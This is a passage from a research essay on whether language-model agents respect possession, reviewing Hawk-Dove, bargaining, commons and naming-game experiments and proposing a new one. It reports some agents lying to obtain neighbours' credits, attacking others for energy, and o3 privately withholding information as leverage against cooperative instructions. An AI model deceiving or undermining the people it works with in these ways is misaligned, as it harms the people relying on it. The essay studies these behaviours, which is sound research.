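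These agents stopped fighting by deferring to rank rather than by following the Bourgeois rule from the Hawk-Dove game. Holding the food did not protect a subordinate from its superior. The result suggests that repeated contests can produce order among language-model agents without producing respect for possession. However, the prompts told GPT-3.5 Turbo to put ethics aside, so the result is not evidence of what it would have done without that instruction.

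Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, also let agents rob each other, this time in a simulated band of hunter-gatherers. The prompt gave each agent a moral outlook, from pure selfishness to concern for everyone, and offspring inherited their parents' outlook. Selfish agents did badly across 20 runs. But Zhou and colleagues describe individual agents as following instructions, and they draw conclusions only about which outlooks spread. An agent that doesn't rob others because its prompt describes it as caring has shown that it can act out an assigned role.

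### The words "steal" and "game"

A single word can introduce a norm into an experiment, even without an instruction. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, examined this with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money and the other must accept. They gave GPT-4 the instructions from 108 experiments with people and asked it to predict how 1,000 participants would choose.

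Six of the experiments offered an all-or-nothing choice with the same amounts of money, and differed only in the verb used in the instructions. When the generous option was to "boost" the other person, 5 per cent of people chose it. When the selfish option was to "steal", 29 per cent declined it. GPT-4 predicted that 36.8 per cent would be generous with "boost" and 55 per cent with "steal". It greatly overestimated generosity in both cases, but the difference between its predictions, 18 percentage points, was close to the actual 24. It failed to predict some of the smaller differences between the other verbs.

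GPT-4 also overestimated people's generosity in eight games that let the first player take some of the other player's money as well as give. The average transfer was negative, meaning people took more than they gave, but GPT-4 predicted a positive one. Its predictions were no more accurate for experiments published before 2021, when its training data ended, than for later ones. This makes it less likely that the model was simply repeating published results.

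Capraro and colleagues tested whether models recognize that a word deters people, not whether the word deters the models themselves. But their results expose a weakness in Emergence World, where the tool for taking credits has the word "steal" in its name. That name implies that the credits belong to someone else and that taking them is wrong. A Claude agent might have used the same tool if it had been called "reallocate credits". Fabbri and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with people by calling the two choices A and B.

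The word "game" seems to have reduced attacks, though agents might be expected to attack more freely if they thought nobody could really get hurt. GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from three to none. (In the paper's text, the change for Gemini 2.5 Flash is the opposite of the one in its table.) Masumori and Ikegami infer that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a survival instinct rather than strategic play. The word "player" may also have suggested fair play, or the change may be due to chance. If the sentence made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would appear in about 8 per cent of experiments of this size.

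Nearly identical prompts produced attack rates of 83 and 17 per cent, which makes it hard to infer a stable norm from a simulation. People could rely on a norm only if agents followed it whether or not they believed their surroundings were real, which is presumably why OpenAI now tells its models to treat side effects as real by default.

### Which explanations remain

The table compares four cases of restraint with the explanations that compete with an inherited norm.

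| Restraint | Obeying a stated rule | Avoiding harm | Not considering the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 never stole in its own town | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| GPT-5-mini committed almost no crimes in its own town | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked for energy | Ruled out | Possible | Unlikely |
| GPT-4.1 never attacked for energy | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |

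The last column depends on what else the agents did. The agents in the Claude town used most of the tools available, and their prompt mentioned theft every turn. Claude 3.5 Haiku actively shared energy, and the form every agent filled in at each step had a line for attacks just below the one for sharing. GPT-4.1 left both lines unused in the harshest trials. It may have decided against killing or paid little attention to the other agent.

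Aversion to harm is the hardest rival explanation to exclude, because in both simulations the thing taken kept its holder alive. The false pleas in the Claude town are slight evidence against it, since each credit an agent got by lying was one a neighbour could have used to recharge. But losing a single credit is a small harm, and the liars may not have expected it to matter.

Researchers could separate the two by letting agents take from a holder who would not suffer for it. The Sugarscape grid already provides half of this comparison, because the models readily gathered energy no one held. Suppose an agent could also draw 50 units from a neighbour's store without killing or weakening the neighbour, and an unclaimed source of the same size lay two cells further away. The prompt would use a neutral word for drawing from the store, and no rule would forbid it. An agent that walked past the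 store to the unclaimed source would spend four extra units of energy to leave the neighbour's holdings alone, and neither a rule nor concern for the neighbour's survival would explain why.

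## Do existing holdings count as claims when agents share and bargain?

An agent that wants what another agent holds can also bargain for it. Each side's *disagreement point* is what it keeps if the talks fail. Suppose one agent holds 8 hours of computing time and another holds 2, and pooling their work would save 4 more. Their disagreement points are 8 and 2 hours, and a deal would give them 14 hours to divide.

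If the agents respect each other's holdings, they negotiate only over the extra 4 hours, and splitting those equally leaves them with 10 and 4. If they ignore the holdings, they split all 14 hours equally and get 7 each. The split is therefore a sign of whether a model treats holdings as claims.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such problems in 1950. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) explains that it selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. If the first agent gains g hours, the other gains 4 − g, and g(4 − g) is largest when g is 2, so the agents end up with 10 and 4 hours. But if both agents would lose their holdings when talks fail, each agent's gain is measured from zero, and the same formula gives them 7 hours each. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which uses bargaining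 for reinforcement learning, notes that equal disagreement points lead to an equal division of the gains.

A split of 10 and 4 may therefore reflect bargaining power instead of respect for existing holdings. The agent with 8 hours would lose one by accepting 7, so it has a selfish reason to refuse, and the other agent may offer 10 only because it expects that refusal. Bargaining power also depends on options outside the talks. *PieArena* (2026) defines a party's best alternative to a deal as the most valuable thing it could get by walking away, such as an offer from someone else.

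A cleaner test would make both agents lose everything if they failed to agree, so that neither had the stronger bargaining position. If the agent with 2 hours still proposed a split of 10 and 4, it would be treating the other agent's 8 hours as a claim.

Models may lean somewhat towards an equal split of 7 hours each. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), most models were more willing than people to call a division fair if it was envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer someone else's share. An agent left with 4 hours would prefer the other's 10, so only the equal split is envy-free. But envy-freeness doesn't depend on who held what beforehand, so a model could favour it for unclaimed goods and still respect existing holdings.

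### Trading goods and money

In one of the three bargaining games in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), one model started with 25 units of good X and 5 of good Y, and the other had the reverse. The prompt told each to maximise its total resources, and a player who made no deal kept what it had. But because both started with 30 units, respecting the holdings and ignoring them lead to the same totals, so the game cannot show which the models did.

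GPT-4 readily offered to give up its own goods. It often proposed trades such as 10 X for 3 Y, which would have left it with 7 fewer units in total, and said that it wanted to diversify. It may have read the vague goal as a reason to value variety, so these offers weren't necessarily generous.

In another game, a seller had an object that cost 40 units of an invented currency to make, and a buyer with 100 units was willing to pay up to 60. Nash's solution is the midpoint, 50. Most pairs settled below it, and as the buyer, GPT-4 paid 41 on average. The buyer's money is a holding too, and respecting both holdings requires only that neither side trade at a loss. Any price from 40 to 60 meets that condition. Where the price falls within that range depends on bargaining, so a low price doesn't by itself show weak attachment to the object.

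Newer models did not settle on the midpoint either. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the game with six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller and poorly as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. They then had these two models play against copies of themselves, and varied the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit from 10 to 90. Sellers did better until the gap reached about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini, above which buyers did better.

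Ríos and colleagues suggest that Gemini valued the object more when it was selling, which would resemble an endowment effect. A simpler explanation is that Gemini asked for a similar markup every time, since a seller in this game knows only its own cost. Most of the benefit of a wider gap between that cost and the buyer's value would then go to the buyer. The models' first offers also clustered at round figures, especially 50, across a range of costs, and those offers strongly predicted the final price, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

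*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 216 people. Each of three players started with ten chips of every colour and had private values for most colours. A player's payout was the increase in the value of its chips, so the starting chips were its disagreement point. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have left them worse off.

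GPT-4o's groups still captured about as much of the possible gain as people did, because other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted these offers. Qian and colleagues suspect that training on cooperative dialogue made the models so accommodating. Since everyone began with the same number of chips, the experiment measures how readily a model gives up its own holdings, not whether it recognises a larger holding as a larger claim.

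*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a broader test, a contest in which 25 teams built agents on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The agents faced five kinds of social problem, including one in which fruit merchants haggled over prices, and scored well if they found deals that benefited both sides. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores were lower in scenarios that called for negotiation. A merchant could respect who owned the fruit and still score badly by missing a good deal.

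### A market in people's belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded people's actual belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee had a budget of $100. Claude agents then bargained on the employees' behalf for a week over the company's messaging service, closing deals without checking with them first. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard.

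Each side's disagreement point in this market was what it already had. If the agents reached no deal, the seller kept the snowboard and the buyer kept the money. Because agents could obtain goods only by agreement, the market shows that Claude can trade within property rules, but not whether it would follow them if it could break them.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals did not count, and in two of them it randomly assigned some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus did better both as seller and as buyer, so these differences came from bargaining skill. People represented by Haiku rated their deals as fair as people represented by Opus did.

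One employee told her agent it could buy itself a gift, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf, so the company possesses them regardless of who counts as the owner.

### Money that one side starts with

The remaining game in Bianchi and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the cleaner test. One player starts with $100 and the other with nothing, and they have eight turns to agree on a split. Both get nothing if they fail, so the holder's disagreement point is zero despite the $100, and Nash's solution is $50 each.

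The player who started with the money nearly always got the larger share when the shares differed, except when GPT-3.5 was in that role. Claude 2.1 averaged more than $60 against every opponent, even with failed talks counted as zero. We would expect this if both players treated the money as already partly the holder's. But the holder also made the first offer, which can shift the final split towards that offer. Having the player without money make the first offer would separate the two explanations.

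The other player could often weaken any claim the holder had by begging or insulting. A penniless GPT-4 won more than half of the money much more often when the researchers told it to use either tactic. However, insults made so many talks fail that the insulting player's average stayed around $49. These older models could also lose track of who held what. In one game, Claude 2.1 agreed to hand over $10 it did not have, as GPT-3.5 had proposed.

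In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has no say. For *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues told eight models that they had a sum, usually $10, and asked them to divide it between themselves and another participant. They ran each of ten versions of the instruction ten times. Most models tended to split the money equally, and several often gave away more than half. A small Qwen model more often favoured itself. People in such experiments give away about 28 per cent on average.

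In terms of the earlier example, the holdings are 10 and 0 and a deal adds nothing. The game measures generosity, so a split of 5 and 5 doesn't show that a model ignores the holdings. An owner is free to give things away, and a person who gives half her money to a stranger has not shown that she would take half of his. The answers were also unstable for some models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the prompt gave the currency as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin".

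A prompt's wording can suggest possession unintentionally. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one prompt that asks a model to divide $100 in terms of what it will "keep", which suggests that it already has the money. Another prompt mentions only the payment each player receives. Neither prompt includes who earned the $100 or held it first.

The game would be more informative if the other player started with the $10 instead and the model could move any amount in either direction. A model that splits money equally regardless of who starts with it would take $5. A model that gave away $5 when it held the money, but took nothing when the other player held it, would be responding to possession. The taking games that Capraro and colleagues used do not show whether models do this, because GPT-4 only predicted how people would play them.

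The prompt could also vary how the other player got the money, as Fabbri and colleagues did with their tokens. If a model took less from someone who had worked an hour for the $10 than from someone who had won it in a draw, it would be treating how a person got the money as part of their claim to it. In the dictator prompts above, the money is a windfall, so they cannot show this difference.

### Stocks that nobody owns

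Agents may also draw on a shared stock, such as fish in a lake, that none of them holds. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, in which language-model agents with equal rights manage a fishery, a pasture or a pollution problem. Few models sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) attributes most failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences. An agent that overfishes in this game reduces its neighbours' future catches but takes nothing that they hold. GovSim therefore tests foresight and restraint, and an agent that respects possession could still fail it.

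In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave their agents less information, leaving out how fishing would affect later payoffs. In each round, an agent chose how hard to fish, could pay to punish another agent, saw how some of the others were doing, and voted on a group rule. Some agents started with selfish beliefs and others with altruistic ones, such as that the lake should be preserved for future generations. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

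Groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted close to 50 rounds when fish bred quickly, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups lasted about 30. Shared rules seem to have helped groups last longer. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others' success lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 27 for groups that could only vote.

Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved because they caught too few fish. Respecting possession would not have required them to catch so few, since nobody owned the fish in the lake. Agents could punish each other but could not take fish that another agent had caught, so the simulation did not test whether they would leave those fish alone.

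Borah's own simulation gives one agent more power than the rest. Four agents share a pool that starts at $120. After each round, whatever is left doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Ordinary agents can take up to $30 a round. In one version, a "boss" moves last with the same limit. In another, a "king" moves last and can take everything that remains. In a third, the king also announces the size of the pool and may lie about it.

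Each dollar an agent takes adds a third of a dollar to its own payoff, while each dollar left adds a quarter of a dollar to every agent's. A king who takes $60 instead of leaving it therefore gains $5 in that round and costs each of the other three agents $15. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds, and how much the king took on average in the first round of the version without lying.

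| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie | King's first take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | $17.40 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | $25.80 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | $12.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $72.60 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $28.80 |

GPT-4o resembles the human kings in an earlier experiment, who took $18.16 on average. But those people played only once, whereas GPT-4o knew that 11 more rounds would follow and that a healthy pool would pay it again. In the runs that Borah shows in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little at first and a large share in the final round, when they had no later rounds to protect. Self-interest explains that pattern at least as well as respect for the others does.

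The human experiment, by the economists Cox, Ostrom and Walker, compared group and private ownership of the starting money in two versions with the same payoffs. In one, the $120 belonged to the group from the start. In the other, each person started with a private $30 and chose how much to put into a group fund, from which the king could then take. Kings took an average of $18.16 from the common pool but only $0.63 when the fund came from private money.

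People therefore seem to have treated the earlier holdings as claims, even after the holders had put the money into the fund. Gratitude may explain part of the difference, since paying into a fund is kinder than leaving a common pool alone. Borah omitted the private version because standard economic theory predicts the same behaviour in both, and because the human kings had exploited their power mainly in the common pool. But the private version is more useful for studying possession, because a model that had absorbed the human norm would take much less from the private money, while one that reasoned only from payoffs would take the same amount from either fund.

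Borah checked whether the word "king" was prompting models to act like tyrants from fiction. He repeated the king game with the same rules and payoffs, but called the king "Agent D" and the peasants "Agent A". Behaviour hardly changed. GPT-4o mini's dominant agent took 98 per cent of what the others had left, compared with 96 per cent under the old label, and the pool collapsed in all five runs. GPT-4o's dominant agent took 30 per cent under either label, and the pool never collapsed.

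This is reassuring after the large effect that the word "game" seemed to have on attacks for energy. But Borah tested only two models, and their survival figures were already at opposite extremes, with little room to move. The test also changed the agents' titles but not how the prompt described the money. A model might ignore the title "king" and still behave differently if the prompt called the pool someone's savings.

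### Information as a bargaining chip

Some models bargain over things they could share without losing anything. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) divided 100 pieces of information among ten agents, who needed pieces from each other to complete tasks worth $10,000 each. A public directory listed who had what. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept a copy. The prompt told the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue, so each had good reason to send any piece another asked for.

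The researchers compared each model with a simple program that always asked for what it needed and always answered requests. They then had the program handle either the requests or the replies. When the program made the requests, a model could hold up the work by not sending information. When the program replied, a model could fail only by not asking or not finishing its tasks. The figures are percentages of what the simple program achieved.

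| Model | Normal play | Program makes requests | Program answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

The last three models did well when they did not have to answer requests and badly when the group's success depended only on answering them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were withholding information. The evidence is clearest for o3, which called one piece "a great bargaining chip" in its private notes and planned to wait for replies before sending anything. About 39 per cent of its notes contained explicit language about withholding or leverage, compared with none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5-mini proposed direct swaps, although the environment had no market.

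The case against o3-mini is weaker. In normal play it answered about 95 per cent of requests truthfully, and its output fell by two-thirds when the program made the requests instead. A fixed habit of withholding would not explain that fall. The program asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have handled so many messages badly.

o3 treated holding a piece as grounds for asking a price, almost the opposite of the models that gave half their money to a stranger. People do both, and human writing is full of gifts as well as trade secrets, so either habit could be inherited. But refusing to copy information protects an advantage over others, not possession, because the holder would still have the piece after sending it. The agents also had no way to take a piece without asking. The experiment therefore measures willingness to share what one holds, and says little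 about respect for what others hold.

Paying agents $1,000 for each piece they shared nearly tripled o3's output, as we would expect if o3 had been withholding information to get something in return. But its output also rose by 83 per cent when the researchers offered no money and spelled out the procedure, including the rule that agents should send information to those who requested it. Clearer instructions should not have had this effect if o3 had been holding out for something in return. o3 may instead have defaulted to trading because the original instructions left it unclear what cooperation required.

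## How can an inherited norm be told from a convention the agents formed?

Suppose a company runs 24 software agents on one server, and after a week none of them interrupts a job that another has started. They may have behaved this way from the beginning, or they may have learned from a few clashes that interrupting leaves them worse off. The final behavior looks the same either way, so a researcher would have to know how the agents behaved in their first contests and whether another group of the same agents could have settled on a different rule.

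Nobody appears to have collected this evidence for possession. Biologists have long had a suitable game, the version of Hawk-Dove with owners and intruders, which *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state* (2019) traces to Maynard Smith's 1982 work. But no published experiment seems to have put language-model agents in those roles. Xiao and colleagues asked models who owned things but did not let them compete for any. The nearest evidence, from agents that had to agree on a name and from contests in which neither side held the prize, concerns coordination in general rather than possession.

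### How agents settle on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same name. Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. A program repeatedly drew two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters as a name without seeing the other's choice. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed an agent's last five interactions but did not mention a population, so no agent was trying to establish a name for the whole group.

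The populations established a convention anyway. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all the agents were using the same letter within 15 rounds of play, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents with 26 letters to choose from. The winning letter varied between runs, as expected if the choice is a convention.

But some letters became the convention much more often than others. The researchers had shuffled the list for each agent at every interaction, so a letter's position could not explain this. Sometimes the agents had a favourite from the start. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they nearly always started with A, and A became the convention. Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference in their first choice from the ten-letter list, which left out A, but their populations still settled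 on some letters more often than others.

To find the source of this collective bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 agents only two letters to choose from, Q and M. In their first interaction, agents chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, not significantly different from half. They almost always repeated their choice after a match and switched after a mismatch. The bias appeared after two mismatches. Agents that had failed with M and then Q chose M next 85 per cent of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56 per cent of the time overall. Each match on M made another more likely, so M's lead grew until every agent used it.

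The agents had learned this leaning in training, but testing an agent with an empty memory would not have revealed it. The leaning also does not depend on post-training. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the test with the base version of Llama 3.1, using two random strings of characters. The model initially preferred neither string, but a strong leaning appeared by the second interaction.

### Why large groups become predictable

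In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the population size. They used the same payoffs, four models and eleven pairs of words. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent has only 1,365 possible memory states. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in each state, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. This let them study populations of thousands without running the language model for every choice.

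Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, but it could also reverse one or create one among neutral agents. For the pair "her" and "his", agents from all four models started with nearly identical tendencies, but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his". A model's first choice therefore doesn't reliably predict which convention its population will form.

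Larger populations had more predictable outcomes. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but as the researchers increased the population size, the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 62.6 per cent to 72.0, then 98.1, and finally 100. A word that happens to do well early can take over a small group, but such accidents tend to cancel out in a large one, so the agents' shared leaning determines the outcome. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) likewise found that larger populations suppress random drift.

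Above a threshold size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In a few cases, large Llama populations never reached agreement.

These results make it harder to distinguish inherited norms from conventions. GPT-4o agents favoured "African" only after they interacted, so they did form a convention. But in a large population the outcome was certain in advance, because of how training had shaped their responses to success and failure.

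Respect for possession could arise in the same way. Suppose new agents ignore who holds a file, but after a few clashes adopt "the holder keeps it" slightly more readily than "the newcomer takes it". A large population would then come to respect holders every time, even though no agent respected them at the start. This respect would come from a *hidden leaning*, a third possibility besides an inherited norm and an unbiased convention.

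Researchers can also mistake a shared default for a convention. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports five models whose agents matched in all of their first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. With ten names, agents choosing at random would match one time in ten. These agents didn't need to form a convention to match, because they all already picked the first item by default.

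Inherited norms are also harder to identify in groups that mix different models. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), populations that combined models of different strengths usually adopted the stronger model's name. If agents from several developers came to respect each other's holdings, some might have started with the rule and the others learned it from them.

### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated regularity" for a human pattern that a model merely reproduces. They propose three tests for whether a group of agents has a norm of its own, which a researcher can apply without knowing how a model works inside.

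The first is for *regularity*, meaning whether behaviour becomes more alike across the population. For possession, a researcher would record whether each agent fights as a holder and whether it fights as an intruder. Agents forming a convention would start with different rules and come to follow the same one. But agents that all arrive with an inherited norm would agree from the start, so their behaviour could not become much more alike, and a researcher who looked only for growing agreement would miss the norm. A better test would compare the agreement in each round with what chance would produce.

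To test for *social maintenance*, a researcher can remove the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other and see whether the pattern disappears. Animals that all drink at the only waterhole have no norm of drinking there, because they would drink there however the others reacted. In Hawk-Dove, holders maintain respect for possession by fighting back. A researcher could remove that threat by making the holder unable to fight and telling the intruder so. If the prize is worth 4 points, the intruder would then get 4 by taking it and 2 by yielding. An intruder that had held back only to avoid injury should now take the prize.

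An intruder that still held back might have got its restraint from training or formed the habit in earlier contests. People often keep to a norm after enforcement stops, and Anagnou and Salge still count it as a norm if the same community once enforced it. A researcher can separate the two explanations in language-model agents by erasing their memory, because unless someone retrains the model, whatever an agent has learned from the others is in its prompt or stored notes. If an intruder with no memory still held back against a defenceless opponent, its restraint must have come from training or from the wording of the prompt.

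To apply the *multiple equilibria* test, a researcher runs the system many times under similar conditions and checks whether it settles on different patterns. Anagnou and Salge give the example of sharecropping, in which a labourer pays a landowner with part of the harvest. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village divided the crop on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall. By contrast, firms that trade on tiny price differences all end up competing to be fastest. Anagnou and Salge call this *social scaffolding*, meaning that agents' reactions to each other push every group to the same result.

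Anagnou and Salge judge that the naming game passes all three tests, though it passes the last only weakly because of the collective bias. Above the population threshold that Flint and colleagues found, it fails because every group reaches the same word. The other word might also be stable if a population started with it, but Anagnou and Salge do not count outcomes that groups never reach from similar starting points.

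Respect for possession would also pass this test if some populations came to follow the Bourgeois rule and others the reverse. It would fail if all of them became Bourgeois, but either an inherited norm or a hidden leaning could cause that. The agents' behavior in the first contest can distinguish the two causes, because only agents with an inherited norm would already treat holders and intruders differently.

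### Chicken without a holder

Chicken is a close relative of Hawk-Dove in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can go straight or swerve. In the version used in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 1 point and the second loses 1. If both swerve, neither gains anything, and if they crash, each loses 10. Adding one point to every payoff gives the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury penalty of 20. Players who cannot tell their roles apart should therefore go straight 10 per cent of the time.

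Most of the models started near this mix, yielding about 90 per cent of the time. They were prompted to maximise their points and could answer with probabilities, so a model able to apply some game theory could have calculated the figure. The high rate of yielding may therefore reflect calculation rather than a tendency to avoid conflict.

Other models behaved very differently from the rest of their family. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight models play single rounds of Chicken against each other, repeating each pairing 300 times. The 8-billion-parameter version of Granite 4.1 went straight in 96 per cent of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did and earned more. Neither size nor family reliably predicted how a model would play.

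Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in games whose choices were labelled with neutral letters. Twenty scored below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking that combines two versions of Chicken with two games about sending signals. The low scores suggest that these models usually yielded, but the index does not show how often any model yielded in Chicken itself.

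A model that yields in nearly every contest will leave the holder's prize alone, but it will also give up its own prize when challenged. So to show that a model plays Bourgeois, a researcher has to measure how much more often it fights as a holder than as an intruder. The gap is 80 percentage points for a model that fights in 90 per cent of contests as a holder and 10 per cent as an intruder, and zero for a model that never fights.

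Agents can also learn to avoid clashes without any human text. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two agents from scratch to cross a grid. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far side and a large penalty for a collision. One learned to go straight across, and the other to wait or step aside. Which agent took which role depended on which happened to find the reward first. Neither agent held anything, so the roles were tied to the individual agents, much as rank was among the agents that submitted to a sovereign.

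### A proposed experiment

The proposed experiment is based on the naming game, but agents would play repeated Hawk-Dove contests instead of choosing names. Each population would have 24 agents running on the same model, each with a memory of its last five contests. A program would pair them at random and choose one of each pair to be the holder, so that every agent played both roles. The prize would be worth 4 points and an injury would subtract 6, as in the earlier worked example. Neutral letters would stand for fighting and yielding.

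The researchers would run ten populations in each of four versions:

- *Ownership*: the prompt says that one agent owns the prize and the other wants it.
- *Neutral names*: one agent already has the prize in its store, but the prompt does not use words such as "own", "steal" or "intruder".
- *Unfamiliar cue*: neither agent has the prize, and a random mark with no customary meaning distinguishes them.
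- *Intruder history*: the setting is the same as in *Neutral names*, but each agent's memory starts with five contests in which the intruder fought and the holder yielded.

The three explanations predict different results.

| Version | Inherited norm | Unbiased convention | Hidden leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Bourgeois from round one | No gap in round one, then populations differ | No gap in round one, then most populations agree |
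| Neutral names | Bourgeois from round one, if the model recognises possession | Same as above | Same as above |
| Unfamiliar cue | No gap in round one | No gap in round one, then populations differ | No gap in round one, then most may favour one mark |
| Intruder history | Resists the reverse rule or returns to Bourgeois | Usually keeps the reverse rule | May keep it or drift back |

Researchers could measure first-round behavior without running a population, because the agents have no memory of earlier rounds. They could give the model the same opening prompt 10,000 times as a holder and 10,000 times as an intruder, which would keep the margin of error on the gap between the two roles to at most about 1.4 percentage points. If the gap were large with both descriptions of possession and absent with the unfamiliar mark, the model would have had a rule about possession before any interaction.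 A gap only in the *Ownership* version would point to a narrower response to the word "owns".

The later rounds would show whether populations could have gone either way. If each population had an even chance of becoming Bourgeois, the probability that all ten would do so is 1 in 1,024. Ten out of ten would be strong evidence against an unbiased convention, but much weaker evidence against one with a hidden leaning. With a leaning as strong as the one that took 98.1 per cent of GPT-4o populations to "African", all ten would agree on the favoured rule about 83 per cent of the time. With the 62.6 per cent leaning of the smallest populations, the figure would be about 1 per cent. Repeating the experiment with groups of different sizes would help, because a weak leaning should produce more varied outcomes in small groups.

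The *Intruder history* version would measure how strongly agents hold to a rule, but not where the rule came from. Agents might abandon an inherited norm after five remembered contests, since agents in the naming game nearly always repeated a choice that had just worked. A population might also return to Bourgeois because of a hidden leaning. Flint Ashery and colleagues started some Llama 3.1 populations with every agent using the less favoured of two names, and these populations switched to the other without outside pressure.

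Researchers could then add agents that always follow the reverse rule to a Bourgeois population and count how many it takes to convert the rest. They could repeat the test with the rules swapped. In the naming game, the share of such committed agents needed to overturn a name ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name. A large difference between the two counts would show which rule the model favoured, even if both rules were stable.

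Small details of the prompt could produce a false result. Stories usually introduce an owner before a thief, so a model that favours whoever the text mentions first would appear to follow the Bourgeois strategy. The prompt should mention the intruder first in half of the contests. It should also avoid calling the agents teammates, because *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) found that a group label alone made agents somewhat more generous to fellow members. The same paper cites an audit in which most reported collective effects among language models disappeared or reversed under proper controls.

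### Recognising the game or calculating the answer

A model might play Bourgeois because it recognises Hawk-Dove from a textbook. In the naming game, as Flint Ashery and colleagues argue, no letter is the right one, so knowing the theory would not help an agent choose. Hawk-Dove is different because its literature presents Bourgeois as the usual solution. Removing the game's name may not stop a model from recognising it. In the crowded-bar simulation that Anagnou and Salge discuss, shortening "El Farol Bar" to "Bar" did not change the agents' behaviour, but the model could still have recognised the problem from its structure.

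A model could also work out the Bourgeois rule by reasoning about its opponent. It might expect the other agent, trained on similar text, to fight for a prize it already holds, and so yield only to avoid injury. Such a model would use the human norm to predict others without having any restraint of its own. This is plausible because the models that Kundu and colleagues tested regularly explained their choices by their own payoffs. When the prompt described the other player as more similar to them, they also reasoned more often that it would decide as they did.

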